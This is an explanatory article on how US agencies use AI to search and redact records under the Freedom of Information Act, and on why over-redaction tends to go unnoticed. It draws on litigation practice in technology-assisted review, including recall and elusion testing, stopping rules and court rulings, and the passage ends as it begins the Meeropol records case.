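# AI in Public Records Disclosure and the Risk of Unnoticed Over-Redaction

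## How a records request is processed and where AI enters

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, lets anyone request records from a US federal agency. Agencies must publish some material without being asked, including their rules and their final decisions in individual cases (Barczewski, 2024, *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*). They must release other records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. An exemption is a legal ground for withholding information, such as personal privacy. If only part of a page is exempt, staff black out that part, which is called redaction, and release the rest.

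Agencies have begun to use AI to search for records, sort them and propose what to black out. Both people and AI can make two kinds of mistakes when reviewing records. A wrongful release discloses text that the agency was entitled or obliged to protect. An over-redaction, also called wrongful withholding, hides text that the law requires the agency to release. Wrongful releases tend to be discovered, but most over-redactions go unnoticed because the requester cannot read the hidden text. This makes it hard to know how often people or machines over-redact.

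Access laws elsewhere work similarly. The United Kingdom's Freedom of Information Act 2000 and the European Union's 2001 regulation on access to documents both give a right to ask, list the grounds for refusal and allow partial release. Many access laws also require officials to weigh the public interest in disclosure. In the UK, an independent commissioner hears complaints before they reach a tribunal.

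### Search and responsiveness

Suppose a reporter asks the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for every email about its inspection of a chemical plant over six months. Under the U.S. Code, the agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply, and normally up to ten more in unusual circumstances. Agencies often miss this deadline. Simple requests took about 49 days on average in the fiscal year ending September 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), although 58 of the 117 agencies averaged 20 days or less.

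Staff first log the request, acknowledge it and work out which office probably holds the emails. FOIA.gov, the government's request portal, has a search tool called Wizard that uses machine learning to direct people to the right agency or to documents that are already public. Baron and Wilczek (2026), in *FOIA’s Future*, expect chatbots to go further and help requesters settle on dates, offices and record types before anyone starts searching. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* (2026), Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has litigated requests for journalists for more than a decade, places acknowledgments, status updates and the removal of duplicates at the low-risk end of his scale because AI does them fairly well and mistakes do little harm. Removing duplicates seems riskier than the other two. Two email threads can match except for one late reply, and if software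 drops the longer thread, the reporter loses that reply without knowing it existed.

The agency then searches for records. Congress defined "search" to cover review "manually or by automated means", so the definition can cover review by a model. Baron and Wilczek write that requesters and agencies still negotiate over keywords, while lawyers in large civil cases use technology-assisted review (TAR), in which a model learns from human judgments about part of a collection and sorts the rest. Baron and Wilczek see no technical barrier to using TAR for FOIA. By 2024, the National Archives had plans for a system that would find records by their similarity to the request and redact sensitive text automatically, according to MuckRock, a news site that also helps people file records requests.

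Someone must also decide which emails are responsive, meaning they fall within the reporter's request. An email that mentions the plant once, in a list of travel dates, might or might not count. A model that scores emails for relevance can make this decision, but its mistakes are harder to see than a bad redaction because a wrongly excluded email leaves no black bar. In fiscal 2025, agencies closed 29.7% of the requests they processed by answering that they had no records. Many of those requesters must have asked for things that never existed or written to the wrong agency, but nobody outside the agency can tell these cases from failed searches.

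### Exemptions, segregability and foreseeable harm

A reviewer now reads the responsive emails for exempt material. The emails the reporter requested could involve four of the exemptions listed in the U.S. Code. The name of a neighbor who complained about fumes may fall under Exemption 6, which covers personnel, medical and similar files whose release would be a clearly unwarranted invasion of privacy. The plant's output figures may be confidential business information under Exemption 4. An official's advice on whether to fine the company comes under Exemption 5, which protects internal memos that an opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain. This includes material covered by the deliberative process privilege, which protects advice and opinions given before a government decision. The timing of the next surprise inspection might fall under Exemption 7, which protects law enforcement records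 only to the extent that their release could cause one of several listed harms.

The two privacy exemptions, Exemption 6 and its law-enforcement counterpart, Exemption 7(C), made up 61% of the exemptions agencies cited in fiscal 2025, according to the Justice Department. Exemption 7(E), for investigative techniques, accounted for another 23%, Exemption 5 for 6%, and Exemption 4 for under 1%. The Department of Homeland Security received 60% of all requests that year, so these shares probably reflect its files more than the EPA's.

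Software finds some of this material far more easily than the rest. Social Security and telephone numbers have a fixed format, and agencies have for years bought programs that find and black them out. Baron and Wilczek regard exempt text that is not a number as the harder problem, as in the reporter's emails. The neighbor's name deserves protection, but the name of the senior official who signed the inspection report usually does not, so recognizing a name is not enough to decide whether to redact it. Privilege for a paragraph of advice can depend on whether it came before the decision and whether the agency later adopted it as policy, and that information may be in another document.

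The reviewer must also decide which parts of each document to release. FOIA requires agencies to release "any reasonably segregable portion" of a record after removing the exempt parts. This duty is known as segregability, and the Department of Justice was already reminding agencies not to overlook it in 1993. If an email contains three sentences of inspection results and one of advice, the agency will normally have to release the results. An agency cannot meet this duty using only a model that labels whole emails as privileged or not privileged, however accurate those labels are.

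In 2016, Congress amended the law so that an agency may withhold information that fits an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. Members of Congress were worried that agencies overused the exemptions, above all the deliberative process privilege. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Foreseeable Harm Standard* sets out the amendment and the rulings on it.

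The leading case arose from a 2007 investigation in which an FBI agent posed as an Associated Press editor to plant malware on the computer of a teenager suspected of making bomb threats. The Associated Press and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives journalists legal help, later sued for records about the affair. In 2021 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the FBI had to explain concretely how disclosure "would", not "could", damage its deliberations. *D.C. Circuit*, the Reporters Committee's own account of the case, describes how the court applied this test to documents for which the FBI had claimed the same privilege. The FBI failed to justify withholding a draft inspector general's report, its comments on that draft and some draft slides, because its reasons would have fit any internal document. It could withhold emails about a letter from its director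 to a newspaper and about approval rules for impersonating journalists, because the judges thought the harm was clear from the context. So even when a model correctly labels a passage "deliberative", the agency must still show that disclosing it would cause harm.

Courts do not apply the test uniformly. Some trial judges treat Exemption 7(E) as already containing a harm test and require no further showing. For business information, a federal appeals court in New York ruled in 2022 that the agency must show commercial or financial harm to the company that supplied it.

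Baron and Wilczek consider foreseeable harm one of the harder obstacles to automating the process. A reviewer needs to know things that are not in the document, such as whether the decision is still open and what the agency has already made public. Baron and Wilczek think this may be beyond today's AI but expect that to change, perhaps soon. The Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), the federal FOIA ombudsman, was firmer, writing in *FOIA Compliance through the 2024 Records Management Self-Assessment* (2025) that AI is no substitute for professional judgment on exemptions and harm. AI may well be no substitute for a careful professional with time to think, but it is less clear that the typical human decision meets that standard. In the impersonation case, the judges noticed that the FBI's sworn explanation was almost identical to one it had filed in 2009, seven years before Congress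 changed the law.

### Reply, appeal and lawsuit

Once the reviewer has settled the redactions, the agency sends the reporter the redacted emails, with the exemption marked at each gap, and a letter giving its reasons. A model can draft that letter. Baron and Wilczek think generative AI could explain withholdings at least as well as agencies do now. The explanations would probably be well written, but a language model can write a plausible reason for withholding almost any passage. In the FBI's case, the judges objected to reasons that could apply to any record.

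The reporter has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, and can ask OGIS to help settle the dispute. If the appeal fails, the reporter can sue. A judge then decides the matter from scratch and may read the records in private. The agency must justify what it withheld, usually with an itemized list called a Vaughn index. But NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Is Dismantling FOIA* describes the usual experience as a missed deadline, a long wait, heavily redacted records and a slow appeal, with a lawsuit as the only option left.

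Few requesters appeal. In fiscal 2025, agencies decided 824,767 requests on their merits, releasing everything in 18.9% of them, part of the records in 74.8% and nothing in 6.3%. About 669,000 requests therefore ended with something withheld. Agencies received 32,059 appeals, roughly one for every 21 of those requests, and some appeals will have concerned other complaints, such as a poor search. The low rate does not show that requesters approved of the withholding, because some got the page they wanted and did not care about the rest, while others did not know what to argue. The backlog of overdue appeals also more than doubled during the year, to 11,652, which is unlikely to have encouraged appeals.

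Agencies could use models at this stage too. Baron and Wilczek imagine an AI "liaison" that stays with a request from intake to appeal, runs the searches, filters for exemptions, shows the requester samples and answers questions about why text is missing. In March 2026 they knew of no agency that had built such an agent into its FOIA process. Showing samples is attractive because it would let a requester object early. Using the liaison on appeal is more worrying, because an agency that checks a disputed redaction with the model that proposed it will tend to repeat the original mistakes.

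### The pressure to automate

Agencies received a record 1,707,197 requests in fiscal 2025, more than twice as many as ten years earlier. At the end of the year 339,671 requests were overdue, 27% more than a year before. Meanwhile, full-time FOIA staff fell by 16% and backlogs rose by 27% across the 15 cabinet departments and ten independent agencies that OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) covers. The Justice Department's later count for the whole government shows a slightly smaller staff loss of 14%, from 5,628 to 4,823.

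The agency figures in OGIS's *Appendix B* (2026) suggest that staff cuts only partly explain the backlog. The Education Department lost 54% of its FOIA staff and saw its backlog grow by 84%. The Treasury lost 39%, yet its backlog did not change. The Defense Department kept nearly all its staff and still ended the year with 42% more overdue requests. Rising demand and harder requests presumably account for a good part of the growth, so rehiring alone might not clear the backlog.

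The FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) includes an early 2026 survey of 193 current and recent FOIA professionals. Of these, 67% were moderately to extremely concerned about the volume of requests, and the remedies respondents proposed included AI to assist with review and redaction. The respondents were volunteers recruited through a professional association and agency contacts, so the percentages are only a rough guide. They named emails as the hardest records to process. Emails are also a problem at the National Archives, which holds 634 million White House emails and has opened less than 1% of them, according to Baron and Wilczek, largely because archivists screen them by hand for personal and other exempt information. A fair assessment of AI redaction has to consider that a slow manual process also keeps releasable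 text from the public.

In early 2025, 18.6% of the agencies that answered an OGIS questionnaire said they used AI or machine learning in FOIA processing. Baron and Wilczek found that this was mostly ordinary litigation software, which searches by keyword, removes duplicates and blacks out numbers. Several agencies adopted new AI redaction tools in 2026.

### The two errors and how to count them

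The usual accuracy figure for a redaction model can badly mislead an agency that buys one. For example, a collection of 10,000 passages might contain 1,000 that are exempt and 9,000 that are releasable. A model flags 950 of the exempt passages and 450 of the releasable ones, and the agency blacks out everything the model flags.

| | Blacked out | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
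| Releasable | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

The model is right about 9,500 of the 10,000 passages, so its accuracy is 95%. Its recall, the share of exempt passages that it flags, is also 95% (950 of 1,000). Its precision, the share of flagged passages that are exempt, is only 68% (950 of 1,400). The remaining 32% is the wrongful-withholding rate, the share of redacted passages that the public had a right to read.

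The model errs on only 5% of releasable text, but there is nine times as much releasable text as exempt text, so even this low error rate produces many wrongful withholdings. With the same 5% error on each kind of passage, the wrongful-withholding rate (the share of withheld passages that should have been released) would be 5% in a collection where half the passages were exempt, and 84% in one where only 1% were. A rate measured on sensitive files is therefore a poor guide to the rate on routine ones.

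These calculations also assume that someone knows which passages are exempt. Since 2016, that has meant passages that fit an exemption and would cause foreseeable harm if released. Suppose the people who labeled the test passages checked only whether each one fit an exemption, and that releasing 200 of the 950 correctly flagged passages would harm nobody. The agency should then have released 650 of the 1,400 blacked-out passages, or 46%, but the test result would still be 32%.

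The agency is also more likely to learn about a missed redaction than an over-redaction. If one of the 50 missed passages contains the neighbor's name, the neighbor may well find out and has good reason to complain. Journalists may write about it, and the agency can look up the exact line. For each of the 450 over-redactions, the reporter sees only a bar and an exemption number, and must decide whether to spend months contesting it without knowing whether the hidden text matters. Agency staff can read the text but have little reason to go back to it unless someone objects.

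This imbalance can push a model toward over-redaction. Such models typically give each passage a score, and the agency treats passages above a chosen threshold as exempt. Suppose the agency lowers the threshold after a complaint about a leaked name, and the model now flags 990 of the exempt passages along with 1,350 of the releasable ones. Leaks drop from 50 to 10, so people have less reason to complain about them, and recall rises to 99%. But 58% of the redactions are now wrong, and no one has complained about those.

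People were over-redacting records long before software could do it, and Congress wrote the foreseeable-harm test in response. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), written by a panel of agency staff and requesters, still criticizes a "runaway exemption system" and incomplete releases under administrations of both parties. The share of requests that agencies granted in full fell from 16% in fiscal 2023 to 12% in 2024, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024*, and the Justice Department's figure for 2025 is 9.5%. That decline could reflect a change in what people request or growing secrecy, and the totals don't show which. Past decisions matter for AI because developers commonly train and test redaction models on them. If reviewers withheld too much, a model that copies them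 faithfully will too, and tests based on their decisions will score it highly.

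## Machine review in lawsuits and how its completeness is tested

Companies facing lawsuits began sorting documents with models years before most FOIA offices considered it, and their opponents had an incentive to look for what the models missed. In a US civil case, each side must give the other the documents it requests, except privileged ones. A large company may hold millions of emails, of which a few thousand are relevant to the dispute. Reading them all costs too much, so lawyers turned to technology-assisted review (TAR). They have argued ever since about how to tell whether a review is complete.

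### From seed set to cutoff

The first US court opinion to approve TAR came in February 2012. Five women had accused the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, of paying women less than men and promoting them more slowly. Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, had to decide how MSL would search about three million electronic documents. *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (Peck, 2012) describes the search plan in enough detail to show how TAR works.

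MSL's senior lawyers first read a random sample of 2,399 documents and marked each one relevant or not. They added documents they had chosen by judgment, the top 50 hits from various keyword searches, and another 4,000 documents found with the plaintiffs' own keywords. Together these made up the seed set, the examples the software used to learn what relevant documents tend to look like. The software could then score every document in the collection from 0 to 100.

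The lawyers planned seven rounds of further training. In each round they would read at least 500 more documents from different parts of the collection to see whether the software was still finding new relevant ones. After the last round they would draw another 2,399 documents at random from those the software had classed as irrelevant and check that none were highly relevant.

In *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) call this a two-phase review because training ends before the main reading begins. In a one-phase review, reviewers read the documents that the model ranks highest and feed every decision back into it until they decide to stop. Continuous active learning is the best-known version. A one-phase review avoids a separate training stage, but its completeness is harder to test because the decision to stop depends on the results so far.

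The parties in the Publicis case had agreed that MSL could use TAR, but they disagreed about the cutoff. MSL wanted to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, at an estimated cost of $200,000. Peck rejected this as a "pig in a poke" because nobody yet knew how many important documents would fall below the cutoff. He accepted the seven rounds of training but warned that he might order more if the software was still producing odd results. MSL also agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document that its lawyers read for training and testing, including the irrelevant ones.

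The plaintiffs still objected, arguing in their *Plaintiff Objections* that formal evidence would have shown the method to be unreliable and that Peck had never asked for any. That April, a district judge upheld Peck's orders, according to eDiscovery Law's *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*.

### The comparison with human reviewers

Peck told the parties that the method did not have to be perfect, only significantly better than the alternatives at much lower cost. The obvious alternative was to have lawyers read everything. A year earlier, *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) had challenged the common assumption that this was the most accurate method.

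Grossman and Cormack used data from a 2009 exercise at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US government research program in which teams searched a collection of 569,034 emails. They chose two teams that had used TAR, one from the company H5 and one from the University of Waterloo. They compared these teams' results with an estimate of how TREC's own assessors, who were law students and lawyers from document-review companies, would have done if they had read every email. The two teams did better on recall, precision and F1, which combines recall and precision.

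The task was hard because only 0.3% to 1.5% of the emails were responsive to any one request. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports that the TREC results ranged from 67.3% precision with 86.5% recall to 88.4% precision with 69.2% recall.

The study has three weaknesses. Cormack taught at Waterloo, so he was partly assessing his own university's entry. The results of two teams in a research exercise may not match what an ordinary law firm would get from the software. Nobody read all 569,034 emails, so the human scores are projections.

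The reference labels are a bigger difficulty. Grossman and Cormack cite work by the TREC researcher Ellen Voorhees, who had different assessors judge the same documents. Their overlap, the number of documents both assessors called relevant divided by the number at least one called relevant, was between 42% and 49%. Voorhees concluded that 65% recall at 65% precision was about the best any system could manage, because people agree with each other no more than that. A team that scores much higher has probably learned the preferences of whoever made the labels. The 2011 figures are now weak evidence about current software or reviewers, but they showed that human review was far from a perfect standard.

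### A blind second reading

By 2018 the argument had moved from whether to allow TAR to how to check it. In an antitrust case over the sale of chicken, Grossman served as special master, an outside expert whom a court appoints to manage part of a case. The resulting order, which appears under the name of the magistrate judge as Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, divides the collection into three groups and takes a random sample from each:

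- 500 documents that the review identified as responsive
- 500 documents that a person read and marked non-responsive
- 2,000 documents that the model ruled out and nobody read

The company combines the 3,000 documents and removes any sign of which group each came from. A lawyer who knows the case then judges every one. Without this blinding, the lawyer would know which documents colleagues had already rejected and might be inclined to agree with them.

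The company scales each result up to the size of its group. Estimated recall is the number of responsive documents the review found, divided by the total number of responsive documents, including those that people rejected by mistake and those nobody read. The other side receives the estimate, a table of all 3,000 judgments and a copy of every responsive, non-privileged document in the sample that the company had not already provided or promised.

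Gilbert treats recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but not as proof of one. At any level of recall, the missed documents may be only duplicates or may include the email that decides the case, so their nature also counts under the order. The order applies to purely manual reviews as well, for which 2,500 documents are sampled from those that people rejected.

### Estimating what a review missed

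Many lawyers use a simpler test that samples only the documents the review marked as not responsive. The share of these that are actually responsive is called elusion. Suppose a review selects 100,000 documents out of a million, and 80,000 of them are responsive. Lawyers read a random sample of 2,400 from the remaining 900,000 and find 24 responsive ones. Elusion is about 1%, which suggests that the review missed about 9,000 responsive documents. It found 80,000 out of roughly 89,000, so its recall is about 90%.

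Another sample of 2,400 might have contained 17 or 31 responsive documents. The textbook margin of error for a proportion *p* in a sample of size *n*, at 95% confidence, is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it is 0.4 percentage points, so the range is 0.6% to 1.4%. The formula is only approximate when the count is small. The exact Clopper-Pearson method, which Lewis and colleagues use for recall, gives 0.64% to 1.48%. The review therefore missed between 5,800 and 13,400 documents, and its recall is between 86% and 93%. This calculation treats the 80,000 as known. The recall range would be slightly wider if that number were an estimate from a sample of 500.

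Samples of about 2,400 documents became common in the field. To estimate a proportion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, a lawyer needs 2,401 documents in the worst case, when half of them are responsive. Adjusting for a collection of three million lowers this to 2,399, the number in the Publicis case. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on that figure. A margin of two points is reasonable for a rate near 50%, but far too wide to tell whether elusion is 0.5% or 1.5%.

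Low elusion is also weak evidence of completeness when responsive documents are rare. Suppose only 10,000 of the million documents are responsive. A review selects 10,000 documents, including 5,050 responsive ones, and leaves the other 4,950 responsive documents among the 990,000 it sets aside. Elusion is 0.5%, half the rate in the first example, yet the review missed almost half of the responsive documents. A review that selected nothing would have had an elusion rate of 1%. The sample is less informative too. If lawyers found 12 responsive documents in a sample of 2,400 from the set-aside documents, recall could be from 37% to 66%.

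Lawyers still agree to tests of this kind. In July 2026, the parties in *James v. Cerebras*, a California case, agreed to an AI review protocol under which elusion should not exceed 3%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). If fewer than 3% of the documents are responsive, as was true for every TREC request in the 2011 study, a review could select nothing and pass. Even if 7.3% of a million documents are responsive, a review that sets aside 900,000 of them can pass while missing 27,000 of the 73,000 responsive documents, a recall of 63%. As further safeguards, the *Cerebras* protocol requires each side to disclose its prompts, how it narrowed the collection before the AI saw it, and which file types it left out.

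Narrowing the collection before the model reviews it can hide many errors. Lawyers often run keyword searches and give the model only the hits. If the keywords miss 20% of the responsive documents and the model finds 90% of the rest, overall recall is 72%, but a test that covers only the keyword hits will show 90%. The chicken order has this gap because its test starts from a collection presumed adequate. Files with badly scanned text can be missed in the same way.

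Robert Illman, the magistrate judge who signed the *Cerebras* order, had dealt with the problem two years earlier in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, where the parties disagreed over whether to measure recall or elusion. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, he ordered each side to disclose its "end-to-end recall", which counts responsive documents lost at any stage. This is a better measure than elusion, but it takes more work to estimate when responsive documents are rare.

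### Deciding when to stop

A one-phase review needs a rule for stopping. The simplest rules are rough guides, such as stopping after a fixed number of rounds or when new batches contain few responsive documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* describes one that ends the review after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every responsive document found. Such rules keep costs down but do not guarantee any particular level of recall.

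Many teams instead keep estimating recall from a sample and stop as soon as the estimate reaches their target. Lewis and colleagues show why this falls short. Suppose every document in a large collection is relevant, the recall target is 50%, and the team picks 10 documents at random beforehand. If it stops once it has come across five of them, it will have read only 45% of the collection on average. Because the team checks repeatedly and stops the first time the estimate is high enough, it tends to stop when the estimate is too high by chance.

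Repeated elusion tests have the same flaw. Some teams sample the unread documents, use any responsive ones they find for more training, and test again later, stopping when a sample contains none. Suppose 1% of the unread documents are responsive and each sample contains 300. A single test will find no responsive documents about 5% of the time. A team that runs ten such tests without improving its review has about a 40% chance of passing at least one. If a lawyer then reports only the last test, the result is accurate but misleads the other side.

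Lewis and colleagues propose fixing the stopping point before the review begins. The team first draws a random sample and identifies the responsive documents in it. The main review can stop only once it has found a set number of these. For 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, it must find all 14 if the sample contains 14 responsive documents, 45 if it contains 50, or 380 if it contains 457. If a review had found exactly 80% of the responsive documents, the chance that it had found all 14 in the sample would be 0.8 to the 14th power, or 4.4%. With 13 documents the chance would be 5.5%, above the 5% limit for 95% confidence.

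Using only 14 documents saves work at the start, but the team may later have to read nearly everything to find the last of them. A larger sample lets the team stop closer to 80%. However, when 1% of a collection is responsive, finding 50 responsive documents at random means reading about 5,000.

Another approach estimates how many responsive documents exist in total. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) offers an optimistic version, which uses the best estimate, and a conservative one, which uses the upper end of its confidence interval. Suppose a team has found 8,000 responsive documents, and the best estimate of the total is 9,000, with an upper limit of 10,000. Estimated recall is 89% under the optimistic version and 80% under the conservative one.

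The choice of target also matters because companies have a reason to reach it but none to go beyond it. Courts have punished parties for missing their stated targets, but as Lewis and colleagues point out, a company that would rather hand over nothing but must produce 80% is unhappy when its contractor delivers 90%.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can review documents without a training set. Lawyers write a prompt that explains the case and what counts as responsive, and the model labels each document and gives its reasons. In *Guardrails Before Greenlights*, a forecast for 2026, the law firm Winston & Strawn noted that no court had yet decided whether lawyers could rely on such a model for the final decision.

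The best recent evidence comes from a test that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026, using 45,004 documents from lawsuits against opioid makers. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 responsive. Measured against the expert's labels, a language-model tool called Relativity aiR had 87.7% recall and 28.6% precision. An older machine-learning tool from the same company, used with human reviewers, had 64.4% recall and 39.2% precision.

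Cormack and Grossman reanalyzed the data and found that the comparison between the older tool and the language model was unfair. Contract lawyers had read the older tool's selections, and only documents that they also marked responsive counted toward its recall. The language model's selections were not filtered this way. With the filter applied to both, recall was 64% for the older tool and 59.5% for the language model. Without it, the figures were 97.2% and 88%. The 97.2% is not very impressive, because the older tool had selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents for the lawyers to read.

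A more useful comparison is with a method that Cormack and Grossman had developed a decade earlier. They trained it on the contract lawyers' decisions about 2,000 documents, and it roughly matched the language model. Once the documents had been prepared, it ran in eight seconds. Cormack and Grossman have a stake in that result, and the test covered one famous case and one set of prompts. Still, the result gives agencies little reason to assume that a language model will find more records than older software.

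The reviewers' disagreement accounts for much of the gap between the scores. The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert called responsive, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents that the lawyers called responsive. Even one person's judgments shift over time. Cormack and Grossman cite an earlier study in which a state archivist judged the same records twice, and the two sets marked as restricted overlapped by only 64%. A model that copied the first set perfectly would have appeared to make many mistakes when scored against the second.

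The language model's low precision matters less in a lawsuit than it would in redaction. The expert judged that about seven in ten of the documents the model selected were not responsive, which mostly means extra reading. If a redaction model were equally imprecise, about seven in ten of its redactions would be wrong.

The first federal ruling, *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, came within weeks of the Redgrave test. Subscribers had accused LinkedIn of monopolizing professional networking. The company used 25 keyword searches to narrow its files, then used aiR to make the final decisions on 204,444 documents, with people checking samples. The plaintiffs did not object to the AI itself, but they wanted LinkedIn to drop the keyword searches, run aiR on the complete files, and disclose its elusion estimates, its error rates and the number of people checking the results. The judge refused all three requests.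 In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026), now a lawyer in private practice, sees the ruling as an extension of his own 2012 decision.

The plaintiffs in *Schulte* got much less than those in the Publicis case, who could see the documents behind the training and the tests. The judge in *Schulte* held that the plaintiffs must first show a "specific deficiency" in what LinkedIn had produced. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that only the side that holds the documents can measure elusion. The plaintiffs therefore needed evidence of a deficiency before they could get the figures most likely to reveal one.

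Other courts have been more demanding. EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific* covers a March 2025 ruling in *Andersen v. Stability AI* that the parties' protocol should address validation. In June 2025, a judge let Uber check samples of the social media posts that opposing lawyers had sorted, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reported in December that a judge had required one side to disclose the prompts its expert's team had used to choose documents for her. The team had not kept a complete record of them. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* describes the older TAR rulings on disclosure as split and predicts that courts will keep disagreeing where the parties have no protocol.

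### The argument for using TAR on public records

Jason Baron, a former director of litigation at the National Archives, has argued for AI search in both lawsuits and FOIA offices for about 20 years. In *The Case For Applying AI to FOIA Processing*, Baron (2023) first points out that keyword searches of millions of emails return huge numbers of irrelevant documents, which someone must read, and still miss many relevant ones. Lawyers at some agencies already use technology-assisted review (TAR) when someone sues the government, but few FOIA offices do, so an agency may search more thoroughly for an opponent in court than for a member of the public who requests records.

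Baron is also concerned about the screening that follows the search. Almost all the White House emails at the National Archives are still closed, mainly because there are too many to screen rather than because an official decided to keep them secret. On this view, delay is a denial of access. A reporter who gets 80% of the relevant emails this year may well be better off than one who waits five years for 95%.

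That argument is convincing for search but weaker for exemptions. In search, an imperfect model would replace keyword searches that almost nobody tests, and without it no one would look at many of the records at all. A fast search that misses some emails still gives the reporter more than no search, but fast redaction can permanently remove text that a slower reviewer would have released.

Baron's later essay, *Further Thoughts on FOIA's Future*, is more cautious about language models. He remains skeptical of the enthusiasm for them in litigation until someone rigorously compares them with other kinds of AI. He wants people to review a model's exemption decisions, and he rejects AI as a reason to cut FOIA staff. He also cites a proposal that agencies tell requesters when they have used AI to search, redact or write replies.

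Courts can demand better searches in FOIA cases too. In July 2012, Judge Shira Scheindlin, of the same New York court as Peck, ruled in *National Day Laborer Organizing Network v. ICE*. Immigrant rights groups had asked Immigration and Customs Enforcement and other agencies for records about a program that used fingerprints from local jails to find people to deport. Scheindlin held that she could not judge the searches without knowing which terms the agencies had used and how they had combined them, and she would not assume that employees had searched well. She told the two sides to agree on new terms and, if necessary, test and refine them. She also recognized machine learning as an alternative to keywords. But the groups had to sue to get this ruling, which most requesters never do.

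### Where the comparison with lawsuits breaks down

Litigants have more say in the search than most requesters do. The Publicis plaintiffs had worked for the company they were suing, so they could suggest useful keywords, and they had a consultant to question the software. The *Cerebras* parties negotiated sample sizes and disclosure of prompts before the review began. A FOIA requester usually just sends a description of the records and waits for a reply. Even the *Schulte* plaintiffs knew which tool LinkedIn was using and how many documents it would review, which is more than an agency typically tells a requester.

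The responsible lawyer in a lawsuit has to sign a statement that the response rests on a reasonable inquiry, and a judge can impose penalties if it does not. The two sides often hold copies of the same emails, so a gap in one side's documents may show up in the other's. A reporter who requests an agency's emails about a plant inspection seldom has another copy to compare.

Another problem is that the tests measure how many responsive documents were missed, not how many were wrongly withheld. Under the chicken order, documents withheld as privileged count as found. Suppose a company finds 80,000 responsive documents, misses 9,000 and withholds 30,000 of those it found as privileged, 10,000 of them wrongly. Its recall is about 90%, the same as if it had withheld none wrongly. The expert in the chicken case did also judge privilege, so any wrongly withheld document in the sample would have gone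 to the other side.

High recall benefits the requester only in a search, where it means they get more of the records they asked for. A vendor that reports 95% recall for a redaction tool has measured how well the tool prevents leaks.

An elusion test has the same limitation. An agency that samples the text its model left visible can find names and other exempt details the model missed, but it can't find over-redactions, because those are in the hidden text. To estimate how many there are, someone who is allowed to read the hidden text has to sample the redactions, as judges have sometimes done with withheld records.

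## How courts and researchers estimate what was wrongly withheld

A requester who challenges a redaction in court has to argue about text that only the agency has read. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, addressed this problem in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973). Robert Vaughn, a law professor, had asked the Civil Service Commission for its reports on how federal agencies managed their staff. The Commission refused, claiming that three exemptions covered the reports as a whole. Its only evidence about their contents was a sworn statement from the official in charge, who gave his opinion that they were exempt without describing them. The trial judge accepted this, and Vaughn appealed.

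The Commission claimed, among other things, that the reports contained private details about individuals. Vaughn couldn't show otherwise. He could argue only that the privacy exemption was narrow and that management reports were unlikely to contain much personal information. He also couldn't tell whether staff could have removed the private details and released the rest.

### The index and the judge's private reading

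A judge can read disputed records in private, but the D.C. Circuit did not think this was enough. The records in the case probably ran to many hundreds of pages, and a judge reading alone has no requester present to point out weak claims for withholding text. Judges hearing an appeal would have to read the records again.

The court also thought the existing procedure rewarded over-redaction. An agency lost little by refusing a request, while releasing the records might embarrass it and encourage more requests. Because judges had to check the agency's claims, its best strategy was to claim every possible exemption for as much text as it could. If there were too many records for a judge to read, the agency might even win by pointing to a few pages that were clearly exempt.

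The court required agencies to provide an itemized list, now called a Vaughn index. The agency divides the records into manageable parts and states which exemption it claims for each part and why. The two sides drop the items they agree on, and the judge rules on the rest one by one. A judge with too much to read may appoint a special master to help. In 1988 the same court let a trial judge keep a security-cleared master to draw a representative sample from 14,000 pages of national security records, according to the Justice Department's *FOIA Post*.

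An index gives the requester something to argue against, but the agency writes it, and it contains no error rate. Some agencies also use codes. FOIA Wiki's *Vaughn Indices* describes how they divide an exemption into categories, explain each category once and mark the code on each document. This saves a lot of work when there are thousands of redactions, but the requester learns little about any particular one.

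### Every hundredth page of the Rosenberg files

Michael and Robert Meeropol are the sons of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953 for conspiring to pass atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. In 1975 they asked the FBI and several other agencies for every record about their parents' case. Over the next ten years the agencies retrieved about 500,000 pages and released about 200,000. The D.C. Circuit's *Meeropol v. Meese III* (1986) describes how the courts tried to check the rest.

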